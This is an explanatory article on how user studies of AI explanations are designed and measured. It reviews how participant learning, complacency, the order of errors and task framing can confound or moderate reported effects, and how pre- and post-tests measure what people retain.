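# How user learning and problem framing can distort user studies of AI explanations

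## What user studies of AI explanations measure

An AI explanation is information, presented with an AI system's output, about why the system produced that output. A program that sorts customer reviews might highlight the words that counted most towards "negative", and one that analyzes medical scans might display earlier scans that resemble the new one. Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) develop explanations in the hope that people who see them will make better decisions, catch more of the AI's mistakes, or understand the system better. User studies test whether explanations have these effects. Participants work through a series of cases with an AI, some with explanations and some without, and the researchers compare the results.

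Most evaluations of explanation methods involve no people. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviews 85 papers that include a user study and puts the share of evaluations that involve users at about a fifth. The rest rely on automatic scores, which may not match what people prefer.

### One study from start to finish

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) tested whether a person and an AI together could be more accurate than either alone, and whether explanations would help. In one task, participants decided whether a beer review was mostly positive or mostly negative. The researchers chose 50 reviews on which their AI was 84% accurate, close to the accuracy of unaided people in a pilot.

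The researchers recruited participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. A landing page explained the pay and the task and gave examples. To continue, each person had to label at least four of six practice reviews correctly. The researchers randomly assigned those who passed to one condition. Some participants saw only the reviews, some also saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence as a percentage, and others saw all that plus an explanation, which highlighted words or phrases in the review. After reading instructions for their condition, participants judged the 50 reviews in a fixed order, spending roughly 17 seconds on each, and learned after each one whether they had been right. They then completed a short survey.

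Participants earned 50 cents for taking part, 25 cents for the survey and 5 cents per correct answer, plus a bonus of 50 cents for accuracy above 90% or a dollar for accuracy above 95%. Because the AI was right on only 84% of the reviews, nobody could earn the accuracy bonus by copying it. On average, participants spent 13 minutes and earned $3.35.

Before the analysis, the researchers dropped people whose median answer took under two seconds or who gave every review the same label, which left around 100 people per condition. They compared average accuracies with t-tests, which estimate how easily chance alone could produce a gap of a given size between two groups, and used a stricter significance threshold to account for the number of comparisons. Random assignment with 100 people per group spreads careful and careless workers fairly evenly, so a clear difference in accuracy probably comes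 from what the groups saw.

In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) coded the designs of 74 studies of people working with AI. The typical study had a single session, no practice trials and no outcome feedback, and the median number of trials was 30. Only 10 studies told participants the right answers in any condition. A more recent experiment on explanations written by large language models, *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), had 320 participants in eight conditions. Participants completed 6 practice trials and 20 test trials for a flat $5.

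The participants are rarely experts. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that 20 used lay people or crowd workers, about 309 per study on average. Seven of the 22 used a simulated AI instead of a working one. About 53% of the studies that Rong and colleagues reviewed put different people in each condition, while about 29% took every participant through all the conditions in turn. The second design needs fewer people, which matters when participants are hard to recruit, as radiologists are.

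### What participants see

Explanations come in a few common types.

- **Feature highlights**, which researchers call feature attributions, mark the parts of the input that pushed the AI towards its output.
- **Examples** are similar cases from the data for which the AI gives a similar output.
- **Counterfactuals** describe a small change to the input that would have changed the output: with a slightly higher income, the applicant would have got the loan.
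- **Written reasons** argue for an answer in ordinary sentences. Bansal and colleagues used these for law-school admission questions, where highlighting words would not necessarily reveal a contradiction between two statements.

Studies usually compare three conditions. In the no-AI condition, participants work unaided. In the AI-only condition, they see the AI's output, sometimes with a confidence score, but no explanation. In the third, they see the output and an explanation.

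Many readers will want to compare the third condition with the first, since that is the difference between having the whole system and having nothing. But that difference has two parts:

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy unaided) = (accuracy AI-only − accuracy unaided) + (accuracy with explanation − accuracy AI-only)

The effect of an explanation is the difference in accuracy between people who see the AI's output with the explanation and people who see the output alone. In the beer review task, unaided participants were right 82% of the time, participants with the AI's recommendation and confidence 89%, and participants who also saw highlights for the AI's chosen answer 88%. Without the AI-only group, the researchers would have found a six-point gain and could easily have credited it to the explanation. The AI's recommendation and confidence raised accuracy by seven points, and adding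 the highlights lowered it by one, a loss small enough to be chance (p = 0.24).

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) made the same separation within each decision by revealing information in stages and measuring the effects of the prediction and the explanation separately.

### What researchers record

Accuracy, the share of trials on which the participant's final answer is correct, is the commonest outcome. Raees and Papangelis found it in 16 of their 22 studies. It is also easy to misread, because it mixes two kinds of trial: those where the AI is right and those where it is wrong. For a task with two possible answers,

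accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − o)

where p is the share of trials on which the AI is right, a is how often participants follow it when it is right, and o is overreliance, how often they follow it when it is wrong. Now suppose an explanation is merely persuasive and raises both a and o by five points. With an AI that is right 84% of the time, accuracy goes up by 3.4 points, though participants have become no better at telling good advice from bad. With an AI that is right half the time, the same explanation would change nothing.

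This is why researchers report overreliance separately, as 13 of the 22 studies did. In the beer study, highlights for the AI's chosen answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong. Because the AI was wrong on only 8 of the 50 reviews, accuracy must have dropped several times as much on those reviews as it rose on the others for the two effects to cancel out.

Counting how often participants agree with a wrong AI can overstate overreliance, because some of them would have made the same mistake unaided. Most of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed therefore had participants answer first, then see the AI's advice, then keep or change their answer. This order lets researchers count how often people abandoned a correct answer for a wrong one.

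In forward simulation, participants see an input and predict the AI's output. This measures how well they understand the AI, not how well they decide. A person could predict all of an AI's outputs without knowing which were wrong. Bansal and colleagues measured final decisions partly because earlier work had found that substitute tasks like this can lead to the wrong conclusion about team accuracy.

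Researchers also ask participants to report their own trust and understanding. They measure trust with a questionnaire, or with a single rating of a statement such as "I trust the system's recommendation". Trust is an attitude and reliance is behaviour, so the two can differ. Someone may distrust a system and have to use it anyway. Similarly, Rong and colleagues note that self-reported understanding often disagrees with what people can demonstrate on a test. In the beer study, 57% of participants found the AI's assistance useful when it came with confidence alone. The figure was 70% when it came with explanations written by a human expert, which added a counter-argument when the AI was unsure, but accuracy did not significantly improve.

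### What the averages say

A meta-analysis pools results across studies. To put different tasks on one scale, it expresses each difference in standard deviations, which measure how widely scores spread. By convention, a difference of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers. On average, people with an AI did better than people without one, by 0.64 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39). Whether participants saw an explanation made no significant difference. In the supplement to the preprint, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), the shortfall is 0.25 across the 142 effect sizes with explanations and 0.21 across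 the 228 without.

That last result is weaker evidence about explanations than it looks. The baseline is the better of the person and the AI working separately, rather than a person who sees the AI's output without an explanation. The comparison between effect sizes with and without explanations is also mostly across experiments, which differ in their tasks, AIs and participants in ways that were not randomly assigned.

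*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks, and made the more useful comparison by running the analysis against each baseline in turn.

| Comparison | Participants | Pooled effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI with explanation against no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) |
| AI with explanation against AI-only | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

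So most of the benefit comes from the AI's output. Accuracy in the beer study's AI conditions had a standard deviation of five or six percentage points, so an effect of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point, or one extra correct review for every four participants.

Even that estimate may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, the chance that flaws in its conduct or reporting distorted its result. A frequent problem was too little detail about how participants were allocated to groups. Low-risk studies showed an effect of 0.05 against AI-only, indistinguishable from zero, while high-risk studies showed 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45). Only four of the 33 studies were high-risk, but without them the pooled effect drops to 0.07, with an interval (−0.01 to 0.15) that includes zero. The type of explanation made no clear difference. The effect was 0.11 for feature highlights, 0.07 for examples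 and −0.02 for counterfactuals, and chance could easily produce differences of this size.

Haag's average leaves out studies in which the same people went through several conditions, because learning and carry-over from earlier conditions would have made their results hard to compare with the rest. It also leaves out forward simulation, and studies that gave explanations only after a task, to teach people for the next one. These exclusions were sensible for averaging comparable results, but the average doesn't show how explanations affect people who have time to learn from them.

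### Confounds and moderators

Learning, and the way a study frames the decision for its participants, can each interfere with a result as a confound or as a moderator. A confound is something other than the explanation that produces or hides a difference credited to the explanation. A moderator changes the size of the explanation's effect. Some invented accuracies for a 40-trial study show both.

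| Group | First 20 trials | Last 20 trials |
|---|---|---|
| A: AI-only throughout | 70% | 76% |
| B: AI-only, then explanations from trial 21 | 70% | 76% |
| C: explanations throughout | 70% | 82% |

Suppose accuracy in group B rises by six points after participants start seeing explanations, and accuracy in group A rises by the same amount without them. Practice is a confound here, because both groups got better at the task by doing it. A researcher who ran only group B could mistake this improvement for an effect of the explanations.

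Groups A and C do equally well at first, but by the last 20 trials C is six points ahead. Both groups have had the same amount of practice at the task, so practice alone can't explain the gap. Explanations do help, but only after people have spent some time working with them, which group B had not done, so practice moderates their effect. Averaging over the whole session would give 76% for C and 73% for A, a three-point difference, when the difference was zero in the first half and six points in the second.

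Framing works the same way. The numbers for A and C can illustrate this if the columns now stand for "brief instructions" and "full instructions". The full version explains the decision problem, including how the study scores answers and how often the AI is wrong. If the AI-only group gets the brief version and the explanation group gets the full one, the difference is 12 points. Six of those points come from the instructions, which are a confound. The other six are a true explanation effect, but it exists only under full instructions, so framing is also a moderator. A mismatch like this can easily happen by accident, since participants who see explanations need extra instruction on how to read them.

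Researchers should remove a confound, for instance by giving both groups the same practice and the same facts, but they need to vary a moderator on purpose and report the effect at each level, because an overall average would hide the differences. Haag's average effect of 0.09, for example, could mean that explanations do very little for anyone, or that they help practised and well-informed participants, whom short studies rarely include. Berger and colleagues found some correlational support for the second possibility when they re-sorted the effect sizes of Vaccaro and colleagues by whether participants had received feedback.

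## How participants change during a session

In the invented 40-trial study, one group improved through practice alone and another through practice plus growing familiarity with the explanations. Real participants change in at least four ways during a session. They get better at the task, they form an opinion of how good the AI is, they learn to read its explanations if it gives any, and they get tired or stop checking. These changes happen at the same time and don't all change the measured effect of explanations in the same direction, so a study's result can depend on its length.

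### Getting better at the task

People improve at most tasks with practice. In *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), participants who saw no explanations reduced their average error by 11%, from 3.23 in the practice section to 2.87 in the test. A second group saw placebic explanations, which have the form of an explanation but contain nothing useful, and reduced their error by 9%. A third group saw explanations they could act on and improved the most, but much of that improvement presumably came from practice too.

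When all participants do the task first without explanations and then with them, as group B did in the invented study, practice makes the explanations look better than they are. The reverse order makes them look worse. If separate groups work with and without explanations and get equal practice, the gains from practice cancel out in the comparison, at least until participants become so good at the task that explanations can no longer improve their performance.

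*Joint Mind Modeling for Explanation Generation in Complex Human-Robot Collaborative Tasks* (2020) shows this ceiling in a small experiment. Its 27 participants worked with a robot in a game inspired by *Overcooked* and did the same task twice. Explanations helped people finish faster the first time. The second time, the groups' completion times did not differ significantly, because the control group had learned what it needed to know from the first run. That group had only seven people, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest remaining difference. The researchers had also excluded two control participants who got lost and never finished, which made working without explanations look easier than it was.

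Suppose an explanation adds 10 points to accuracy in the first 10 trials and nothing after that. A 10-trial study would find an average effect of 10 points, and a 40-trial study would find 2.5. Both results are correct, but the larger one is a better guide for people who will do the task once, and the smaller one (or zero) is better for people who will do it every day.

Participants can also be too good at a task before the study starts to improve much during it. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), researchers tested explanations for noughts and crosses on undergraduates in London, pupils at a German middle school and workers on Mechanical Turk. They found no consistent effect in any group. They suggest that this was because the adults already knew the game and had little room to improve, while the explanations overwhelmed the children.

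Participants can reach the ceiling on one measure while still differing on another. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced a game in which players work out, over repeated trials, which plants help aliens multiply. In an easier version with 43 players, the scores of those with and without counterfactual explanations differed from the fifth trial on. But when the researchers asked afterwards which plants mattered, the two groups averaged a similar 3.2 and 3.0 correct answers. The final quiz alone would not have shown the difference in game scores.

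### Learning how good the AI is

Unless the instructions state how often the AI is wrong, participants start without knowing and get a rough idea by watching it succeed and fail. An explanation can reveal an error, for instance by showing that the AI relied on an irrelevant word. Participants who see the AI's answers without explanations lack this clue, but they can learn from experience which kinds of cases the AI gets wrong. As they do, the explanation group's advantage shrinks.

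Participants may not learn how much to rely on an AI as they gain experience with it. When people get little feedback on an AI's performance, they fall back on rules of thumb that can make them rely on it too much or too little, according to work by Lu and Yin that *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) reviews.

Participants can also think a system's accuracy is changing when it isn't. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed the output of a system that was right 80% of the time throughout, and estimated its accuracy after each of three rounds. The 107 people who checked whether it had found the faces in photographs rated it lower in the third round than in the first. The 144 people who checked whether it had sorted textbook passages correctly into history and computer science thought it got better every round.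 The passages had been shown in a fixed order, so to rule that out as the cause, the researchers repeated the text experiment with 94 students, using every possible order of the passage sets. The estimates rose again.

The researchers think subjectivity explains the contrast. A box around a face is clearly right or wrong, so each mistake lowers people's opinion of the system. In the text task, participants also saw the five words that had counted most towards each answer. Which words matter is partly a matter of opinion, and participants may have come to agree with the system. But the text experiments had no group that saw only the AI's answers, so they can't show whether seeing the words caused the rise. If it did, explanations can keep raising people's opinion of an AI that isn't improving, and a trust questionnaire would find a larger explanation effect after 45 trials than after 15.

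Teaching people about an AI's weaknesses can make them rely on it too little. In *To Err Is AI!* (2024), researchers had participants debug an AI, expecting this to help them judge when to rely on it. The results did not support that, and the researchers warn that people who see an AI's weaknesses may anchor on them and underuse it. This matters for any study that uses examples of the AI's mistakes to teach its explanation group how to read explanations, because the AI-only group would not get that lesson and would start with a higher opinion of the same AI.

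### Learning to read the explanation

Only participants who see explanations have to learn to use them. At first, an explanation takes time and attention, and participants may misread it, so its measured effect starts out small or even negative and grows with use. Short studies would then underestimate how much explanations can help.

The alien game shows such a delay most clearly. In *For Better or Worse* (2023), some players received upward counterfactuals, which describe how a choice could have turned out better, and others received downward ones, which describe how it could have turned out worse. A third group received a mixture, and a control group received no explanations. Every group improved. Players with upward counterfactuals outscored the control group from the fourth trial on, while players with the mixture did so only in the last five trials. The downward group never clearly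 outscored the control group. A study that stopped after three trials would therefore have found no benefit from any of the explanations, and one that stopped a little later would have found a benefit only from upward counterfactuals.

Skill at reading explanations may not account for all of this. Each counterfactual also taught players something about the plants, and that knowledge adds up whether or not they got better at reading. (Whether it survives once the explanations are gone is a separate question.)

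Researchers sometimes suspect that their own sessions were too short. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020) tested explanations for an AI that recognizes activities in videos. The type of explanation affected how well people did the task with the AI, but explanations did not help them predict its output. The researchers had kept the session to around 30 minutes to suit online participants. They believe this left too few trials for people to form a usable understanding of how the AI worked, but they didn't test this with a longer session.

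More time with explanations may not be enough to raise participants' trust in them. In *May I Ask a Follow-up Question?* (2023), one group could question an expert about the explanations they had seen, while a control group only got more time to look at them. The conversations clarified how the explanation methods worked, and trust in the explanations rose. Trust did not change in the control group, though the extra viewing time made one highlighting method seem easier to use and another seem harder.

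### Tiring and growing complacent

A participant who becomes complacent and accepts every output will score exactly what the AI scores, with or without explanations. Complacency therefore moves the scores of both the explanation group and the no-explanation group towards the AI's accuracy, and the difference between them towards zero. One group may become complacent faster than the other. Explanations take time to read, so the people who get them may tire sooner. They may also take the presence of an explanation as a sign that the AI is reliable and stop checking earlier, in which case overreliance would rise faster in the explanation group.

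Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*. They suspected that studies find so much overreliance partly because participants see up to 50 similar cases in a row. Their own participants read 50 short biographies and chose each person's occupation from five options. A simple statistical model's prediction appeared above each biography, and in half of the conditions colour-coded highlights explained the prediction.

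The researchers divided the 50 biographies into ten blocks of five, with exactly one wrong AI prediction in each block, and randomized the order of the blocks and of the biographies within them. This let them measure overreliance every five trials and detect trends that an average over the whole session would have hidden. Bansal and colleagues showed everyone the beer reviews in the same order, so a change late in the session might only have meant that the later reviews were easier or harder.

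Some participants did all ten blocks in one session, while the others took breaks of at least an hour between blocks. The breaks were meant to test whether people follow wrong advice more often because they are tired or because they have come to trust the AI. Breaks should reduce the problem if tiredness is the cause, but make little difference if trust is.

Participants spent less effort as they went on. Straight lines fitted to the results imply that, in the single-session condition, overreliance rose by about 13 percentage points between the first block and the last, from a little under half of the AI's wrong predictions to about 60%. Without explanations, agreement with the AI rose by roughly 11 percentage points over the 50 trials. Time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10 in the single session. In the multi-session condition, agreement also rose and time also fell.

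Spreading the work over several sessions did not reduce overreliance, and with explanations it appeared to increase it. In the multi-session condition, the fitted lines put overreliance with explanations about 2 points above AI-only in the first block and about 20 points above in the last, because it rose in the explanation group and fell slightly in the AI-only group. This result is not solid, because participants complained in the exit survey about the number of sessions, and the format that should have been restful probably annoyed them in a different way. Zhang and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether long studies cause overreliance or whether people come to trust an AI over time however they encounter it.

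The small sample would have made a firm answer difficult anyway. After exclusions, 47 people remained, about a dozen in each of the four conditions. Each block had one wrong prediction, so a condition's overreliance in a block is the share of its dozen or so participants who accepted that prediction. One person changes that share by about eight percentage points, and its standard error is around 14 points, which is larger than the whole rise over the session.

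The two kinds of analysis also disagree about whether the session formats differ. The fitted lines show a highly significant difference (p < 0.001), but a test that compares one overreliance score per person finds no significant difference (p = 0.21). This is probably because the fitted lines treat all ten blocks in a condition as separate evidence, though the same dozen people produced them. Two or three people who habitually agree with computers would raise overreliance in all ten. I would trust the second test on anything that compares conditions, including the 20-point gap. The evidence for the rise over trials is stronger, because the same people contributed to both the early and late blocks, but it needs a larger study.

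Falling response times alone are weak evidence of complacency, because people also get faster as they learn a task. In *Humans and AI Respond Similarly to Task Difficulty*, Davidson (2026) timed 1,854 people as they judged which of two invented social media posts was more likely to break a hate speech policy. Each person judged 15 randomly selected pairs, so the later ones were no easier. The average time was 31.7 seconds for the first pair, 21.1 for the second and 13.2 for the last. More than half of the drop came after a single trial, and some of it was probably just the time it took to read the policy. Participants had no AI help, so growing reliance can't explain the change, and Davidson attributes it to familiarity with the task. The speedup in the biography study is more worrying because participants also accepted more wrong answers as they got faster.

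### Whether early errors matter more than late ones

Every block in the biography study contained one error, so no participant saw a long run of errors at the start. Other studies have deliberately begun with such runs to test whether first impressions of an AI last.

In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (Nourani, Roy and colleagues, 2021), 110 students used an AI tool for searching cooking videos to check whether a kitchen's staff followed a list of rules. Four of the rules involved things the AI recognized well, and four involved things it often missed. Some students started with the rules that showed the AI's strengths and others with those that showed its weaknesses, and only some students in each group saw explanations. Students who saw the strengths first made more mistakes than the others, apparently because they relied on the AI too much. Those who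 saw the weaknesses first underestimated the AI on the things it did well. Explanations did not reduce errors or detectably change how order affected them.

Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2020), in *Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust*, did not detect an effect of rising or falling system accuracy on participants' trust at the end of the study. Their 153 participants reviewed three rounds of 30 photographs in which a simulated system had marked the faces. Depending on the condition, the system's accuracy rose from 70% to 90%, fell from 90% to 70% or stayed at 80%, but it always made 18 errors in total. Participants did notice the direction of change.

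*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-based Interaction* (Pesenti, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test, with 713 people in two experiments. Participants saw blurred photographs with a box where the AI had supposedly located a face, and had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. In the first experiment, 359 people judged 40 images in one session. The AI was right on 60% of the images overall. For some people its accuracy rose from 40% to 80% halfway through, for others it fell from 80% to 40%, and for the rest it stayed at 60%.

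The order of the errors made a small difference, and only on hard images where the AI's box was wrong. On those images, the final boxes of people who saw most of the errors early overlapped the AI's by 19% on average, compared with 24% in both other groups. Pesenti and colleagues interpret this as a lasting effect of early errors. Growing complacency could produce a similar result, because the improving AI made three-quarters of its errors in the first half, when people were fresh, and the worsening AI made three-quarters of its errors in the second. But if complacency were the only cause, the steady AI's group should have fallen between the other two, and its average overlap was instead the same as the worsening AI's group.

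In the second experiment, 354 people did two sessions and heard in between that the AI had been updated. Its accuracy in the first session was 40%, 60% or 80%, depending on the group. The second session was identical for everyone, which isolated any carry-over from the first. Overall agreement with the AI in the second session was 63%, 62% and 61% respectively, with no significant difference.

| | Kitchen videos (2021) | Clear photographs (2020) | Blurred photographs (2026) |
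|---|---|---|---|
| Checking the AI | Search for videos and watch them | Look at the picture | Look at the picture, hard in half the cases |
| Choice of what to inspect | Participant's own | None | None |
| Correcting the AI's output | Not possible | Half of participants | All participants |
| Measures | Task errors, estimates, predictions | Ratings and estimates | Box placement and ratings |
| Effect of order | More task errors after early successes | None detected on trust | Small within a session, none on agreement between sessions |

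The tasks differ most in how much participants had to rely on the AI without checking its answers. In the kitchen study, students had to find and watch videos to check the AI, and each student decided how much checking to do. A bad first impression was a reason to do more. In a clear photograph, anyone can see a misplaced box, so first impressions of the AI matter little. The blurred photographs fall in between, and the effect appeared only where the face was hard to find. This explanation fits all three studies, but they differ in so many other ways that it is at best a good guess.

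The studies may also disagree partly because they used different measures. The earlier, clear-photograph study relied on self-reports, and in the first blurred-photograph experiment order had a detectable effect on behaviour but not on questionnaire answers. The clear-photograph study could have missed an effect on reliance in the same way. Hearing about an update may also matter. Pesenti and colleagues suggest that this makes people reset their expectations, which would explain why nothing carried over between their sessions. The suggestion accounts for the clear-photograph results less convincingly, because only half of those participants heard about updates.

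Prior knowledge may also affect how participants' trust changes during a session. Nourani and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which a bad first impression lowered trust among people who knew the subject, while novices adjusted their trust as they saw more of the system. If that holds generally, studies of crowd workers will tend to understate how much early errors lower experts' trust.

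Of the three studies in the table, only the kitchen study compared explanations with no explanations, so only it can show whether order changes the effect of explanations. Order did change their effect on confidence. Students predicted what the AI would output for a given video frame, and were right about 60% of the time with or without explanations. Explanations made students more confident in these predictions if they had seen the AI's weaknesses first. There was no significant difference among students who had seen its strengths first, because they were already fairly confident without explanations. A study that happened to start with the AI's errors could therefore find that explanations cause overconfidence, while the same study with its trials in another order might find no effect.

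## What explanations teach, and how to measure it after they are removed

A participant who does well with an AI's help may have learned something, or may just be copying good answers. Accuracy during the assisted trials can't show which, because a correct answer scores the same whether the participant understood it or copied it. The difference matters when the AI is unavailable or wrong.

People who work well with AI help do not always work well without it. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) describes two randomized experiments that showed this. In the first, by Bastani and colleagues, high-school students who practised mathematics with an unrestricted chatbot did worse on a later exam than students who had practised without one. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the problem. In the second, Wiles and colleagues gave management consultants GPT-4, a large language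 model, for data-science tasks. The consultants did better on the tasks, but when they later answered questions without GPT-4, they showed no more knowledge than consultants who had used ordinary online resources. AI help can also improve later unaided work. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had lost AI help with cancer diagnosis were right on 88% of later cases, compared with 78% for people who had never had it.

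### Testing people before, during and after

To find out what people have learned, researchers usually test them without the AI, let them use it, and then test them without it again.

1. In the pre-test, everyone judges some cases alone.
2. In the assisted phase, everyone judges more cases, and random assignment determines who works alone, who sees the AI's output and who sees the output with an explanation.
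3. In the post-test, the AI and its explanations disappear, and everyone judges new cases alone.

This gives two results for each group:

immediate benefit = assisted accuracy − pre-test accuracy

retained learning = post-test accuracy − pre-test accuracy

Both also include the effects of practice and tiredness, and of any difference in difficulty between the phases. A control group that goes through the same phases shares these effects, so subtracting its result removes them:

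effect on retained learning = (post-test − pre-test, with explanations) − (post-test − pre-test, control group)

An experiment on building styles, described in full below, shows how much a control group can matter. People who had seen an AI's answers scored 88% in the assisted phase and 65% in the post-test. Without a control group, the researchers could have blamed the whole drop on losing the AI. But the scores of people who never had any help also fell, from 61% to 51%, so nearly 10 points of the drop had some other cause, such as tiredness or harder photographs.

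Explanations should again be judged against the AI-only control group, because people can learn from the AI's answers without being told the reasons. When the AI is usually right, its answers turn every case into a labelled example.

Removing the AI from the screen can itself affect the post-test, by distracting people or putting them off. To deal with this, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) also gave its control group a sidebar in an experiment with 667 people solving fraction problems. The control group's sidebar showed worked solutions they had already seen, and it disappeared at the same point as the other group's AI.

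The post-test also needs new cases that call for the same knowledge, or participants may only be remembering answers. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) used follow-up questions about a task that people had just completed, some of them with an AI. Some of the AI's benefit remained, but the researchers did not call this learning, because nobody had to apply the skill to a new task and the questions came immediately. *Verification Learning Theory* sets a much higher standard by requiring good unaided judgment on unpractised topics months later. The studies below all ran their post-tests in the same session, so "retained" refers to a period of minutes.

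### Explanations with and without a recommendation

*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether people learn about nutrition from an AI that helps them compare meals. Participants chose which of two meals had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each question depended on one fact, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. Each person answered 24 questions in a mixed order, with a pre-test question, an assisted question and a post-test question for each of eight facts.

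The researchers randomly assigned facts, rather than people, to conditions. A participant might get AI help with avocados and none with soybeans. Each person is therefore their own control, and practice and tiredness affect all the conditions alike. *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses a longer version with two assisted blocks and a test before, between and after them. The middle test is the post-test for the first block and the pre-test for the second. Both designs risk carry-over, because someone who gets used to reading explanations for some facts may think harder about the others.

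In the control condition, participants answered alone and were then told only whether they were right. Earlier work had found that people learned no more from this feedback than from none. In a stronger comparison condition, participants were also told the fact after they answered.

Gajos and Mamykina measured learning as a share of the possible improvement. When a score rises, this normalized change is (post − pre) / (1 − pre), so going from 60% to 80% counts as 0.5. When a score falls, it is (post − pre) / pre. They calculated immediate benefit the same way, using the assisted score in place of the post-test score.

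With only two or three facts per condition, the measure can be positive for people who learn nothing. For example, someone who answers two questions in each test, with a 75% chance of getting each one right both before and after, will average about 0.09. So only the differences between conditions are informative.

| What the AI showed | Participants | Immediate benefit | Learning | Learning in the control condition |
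|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 251 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| The same, after the participant's own first answer | 268 | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 221 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three kinds of help improved decisions at the time, but people learned more than the control group only when they were given an explanation without a recommendation. They learned about as much as people who were told the fact after answering (0.32). All the significant differences were replicated with new participants, though the paper gives their number as both 270 and 300.

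Gajos and Mamykina think that people who see a recommendation can act on it without working through the explanation. People who see only an explanation, such as "Avocados are a significant source of fat", have to work out which meal to choose. Consistent with this, people who enjoy effortful thinking learned more from explanations alone than people who don't (0.39 compared with 0.26).

Comparisons between rows of the table are weaker than comparisons within a row, because each row is a separate experiment. Most people in the first experiment were unpaid volunteers who wanted to see their own scores, while most in the third were paid workers. This probably doesn't explain the differences between rows, since the replication used only volunteers. The screen layout also differed, because arrows pointed to the explanation when it appeared alone and to the recommended answer otherwise. The AI was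 always right, so the experiments don't show how people would have done with explanations that pointed to the wrong meal.

None of these experiments had a condition with recommendations but no explanations, so they can't show directly what adding an explanation to a recommendation does for learning. But people who saw both learned no more than people in the control condition, so the explanation can't have contributed much unless recommendations alone make learning worse.

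### Explanations that address a likely mistake

People can sometimes learn from an explanation even when a recommendation comes with it. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2025), participants chose the best of seven exercises for each of a series of fictional people. They did 5 cases alone, then 14 in their assigned condition, then 5 more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14, while unaided people are right about 30% of the time.

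Some participants saw ordinary explanations, which listed the reasons for the AI's choice. Others saw contrastive explanations, which compared the AI's choice with the mistake people were most likely to make, as predicted by a model of human answers. For a 62-year-old who wanted stronger muscles and more flexibility, the contrastive explanation was that resistance training might build more muscle, but pilates would do more for her flexibility.

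The researchers used regression to adjust for pre-test scores, estimating what each group would have scored on the post-test if all groups had started at the same level. For short tests, this works better than subtracting pre-test scores from post-test scores, because a very high or low score on five questions is partly luck that won't repeat.

In the assisted phase, accuracy was 58% with ordinary explanations and 56% with contrastive ones, which is no real difference. In the post-test, it was 39% and 47% respectively (p = 0.02). Anyone who measured only the assisted phase would have concluded that the two kinds of explanation were equally good.

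Contrastive explanations also helped, though apparently less, when the alternative was a random exercise (41%) or the participant's own first answer (43%). The no-AI group scored 32%. The group with ordinary explanations scored higher than the no-AI group by an estimated 0.30 standard deviations, with an interval of 0.03 to 0.57. This difference was not significant after correction for the number of comparisons, but ordinary explanations may well have taught people something.

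The comparisons with the no-AI group probably overstate the AI's benefit. Buçinca and colleagues analysed 628 of the 800 people they recruited. They dropped participants who scored below 20% or chose the same exercise more than half the time, but only from the groups with an AI, which could have raised those groups' averages. This should have affected both kinds of explanation about equally, so the 8-point gap between them is more reliable.

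How competent participants felt did not correlate with how much they had learned, so a questionnaire could not have replaced the post-test.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

An explanation can be wrong even when the AI's answer is right, and people might learn the wrong lesson from it. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested this by asking 160 people to classify photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. Participants judged 6 photographs alone, then 12 in their assigned condition, then 6 more alone. The AI named the right style for all 12.

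The study had four groups of 40: no AI, AI-only, correct explanations and wrong explanations. A large language model wrote the explanations. For the last group, the researchers had it give reasons that did not fit the style it had named, such as "strong vertical lines" and geometric forms for a Georgian building.

| Group | Pre-test | Assisted phase | Post-test | Change from pre-test to post-test |
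|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-only | 51.7% | 87.9% | 65.4% | +13.7 |
| Correct explanations | 58.8% | 92.5% | 72.5% | +13.7 |
| Wrong explanations | 52.1% | 86.0% | 63.3% | +11.2 |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that wrong explanations impaired people's later unaided work, but the test scores give little support for this. The group with wrong explanations finished 9 points behind the group with correct ones (p = 0.085 after correction), but it had started almost 7 points behind, before anyone saw an explanation. The two groups' improvement differed by only 2.5 points, on tests where a single photograph counts for 17, and the difference was not significant (p = 0.97). The group with wrong explanations also finished 12 points ahead of the no-AI group.

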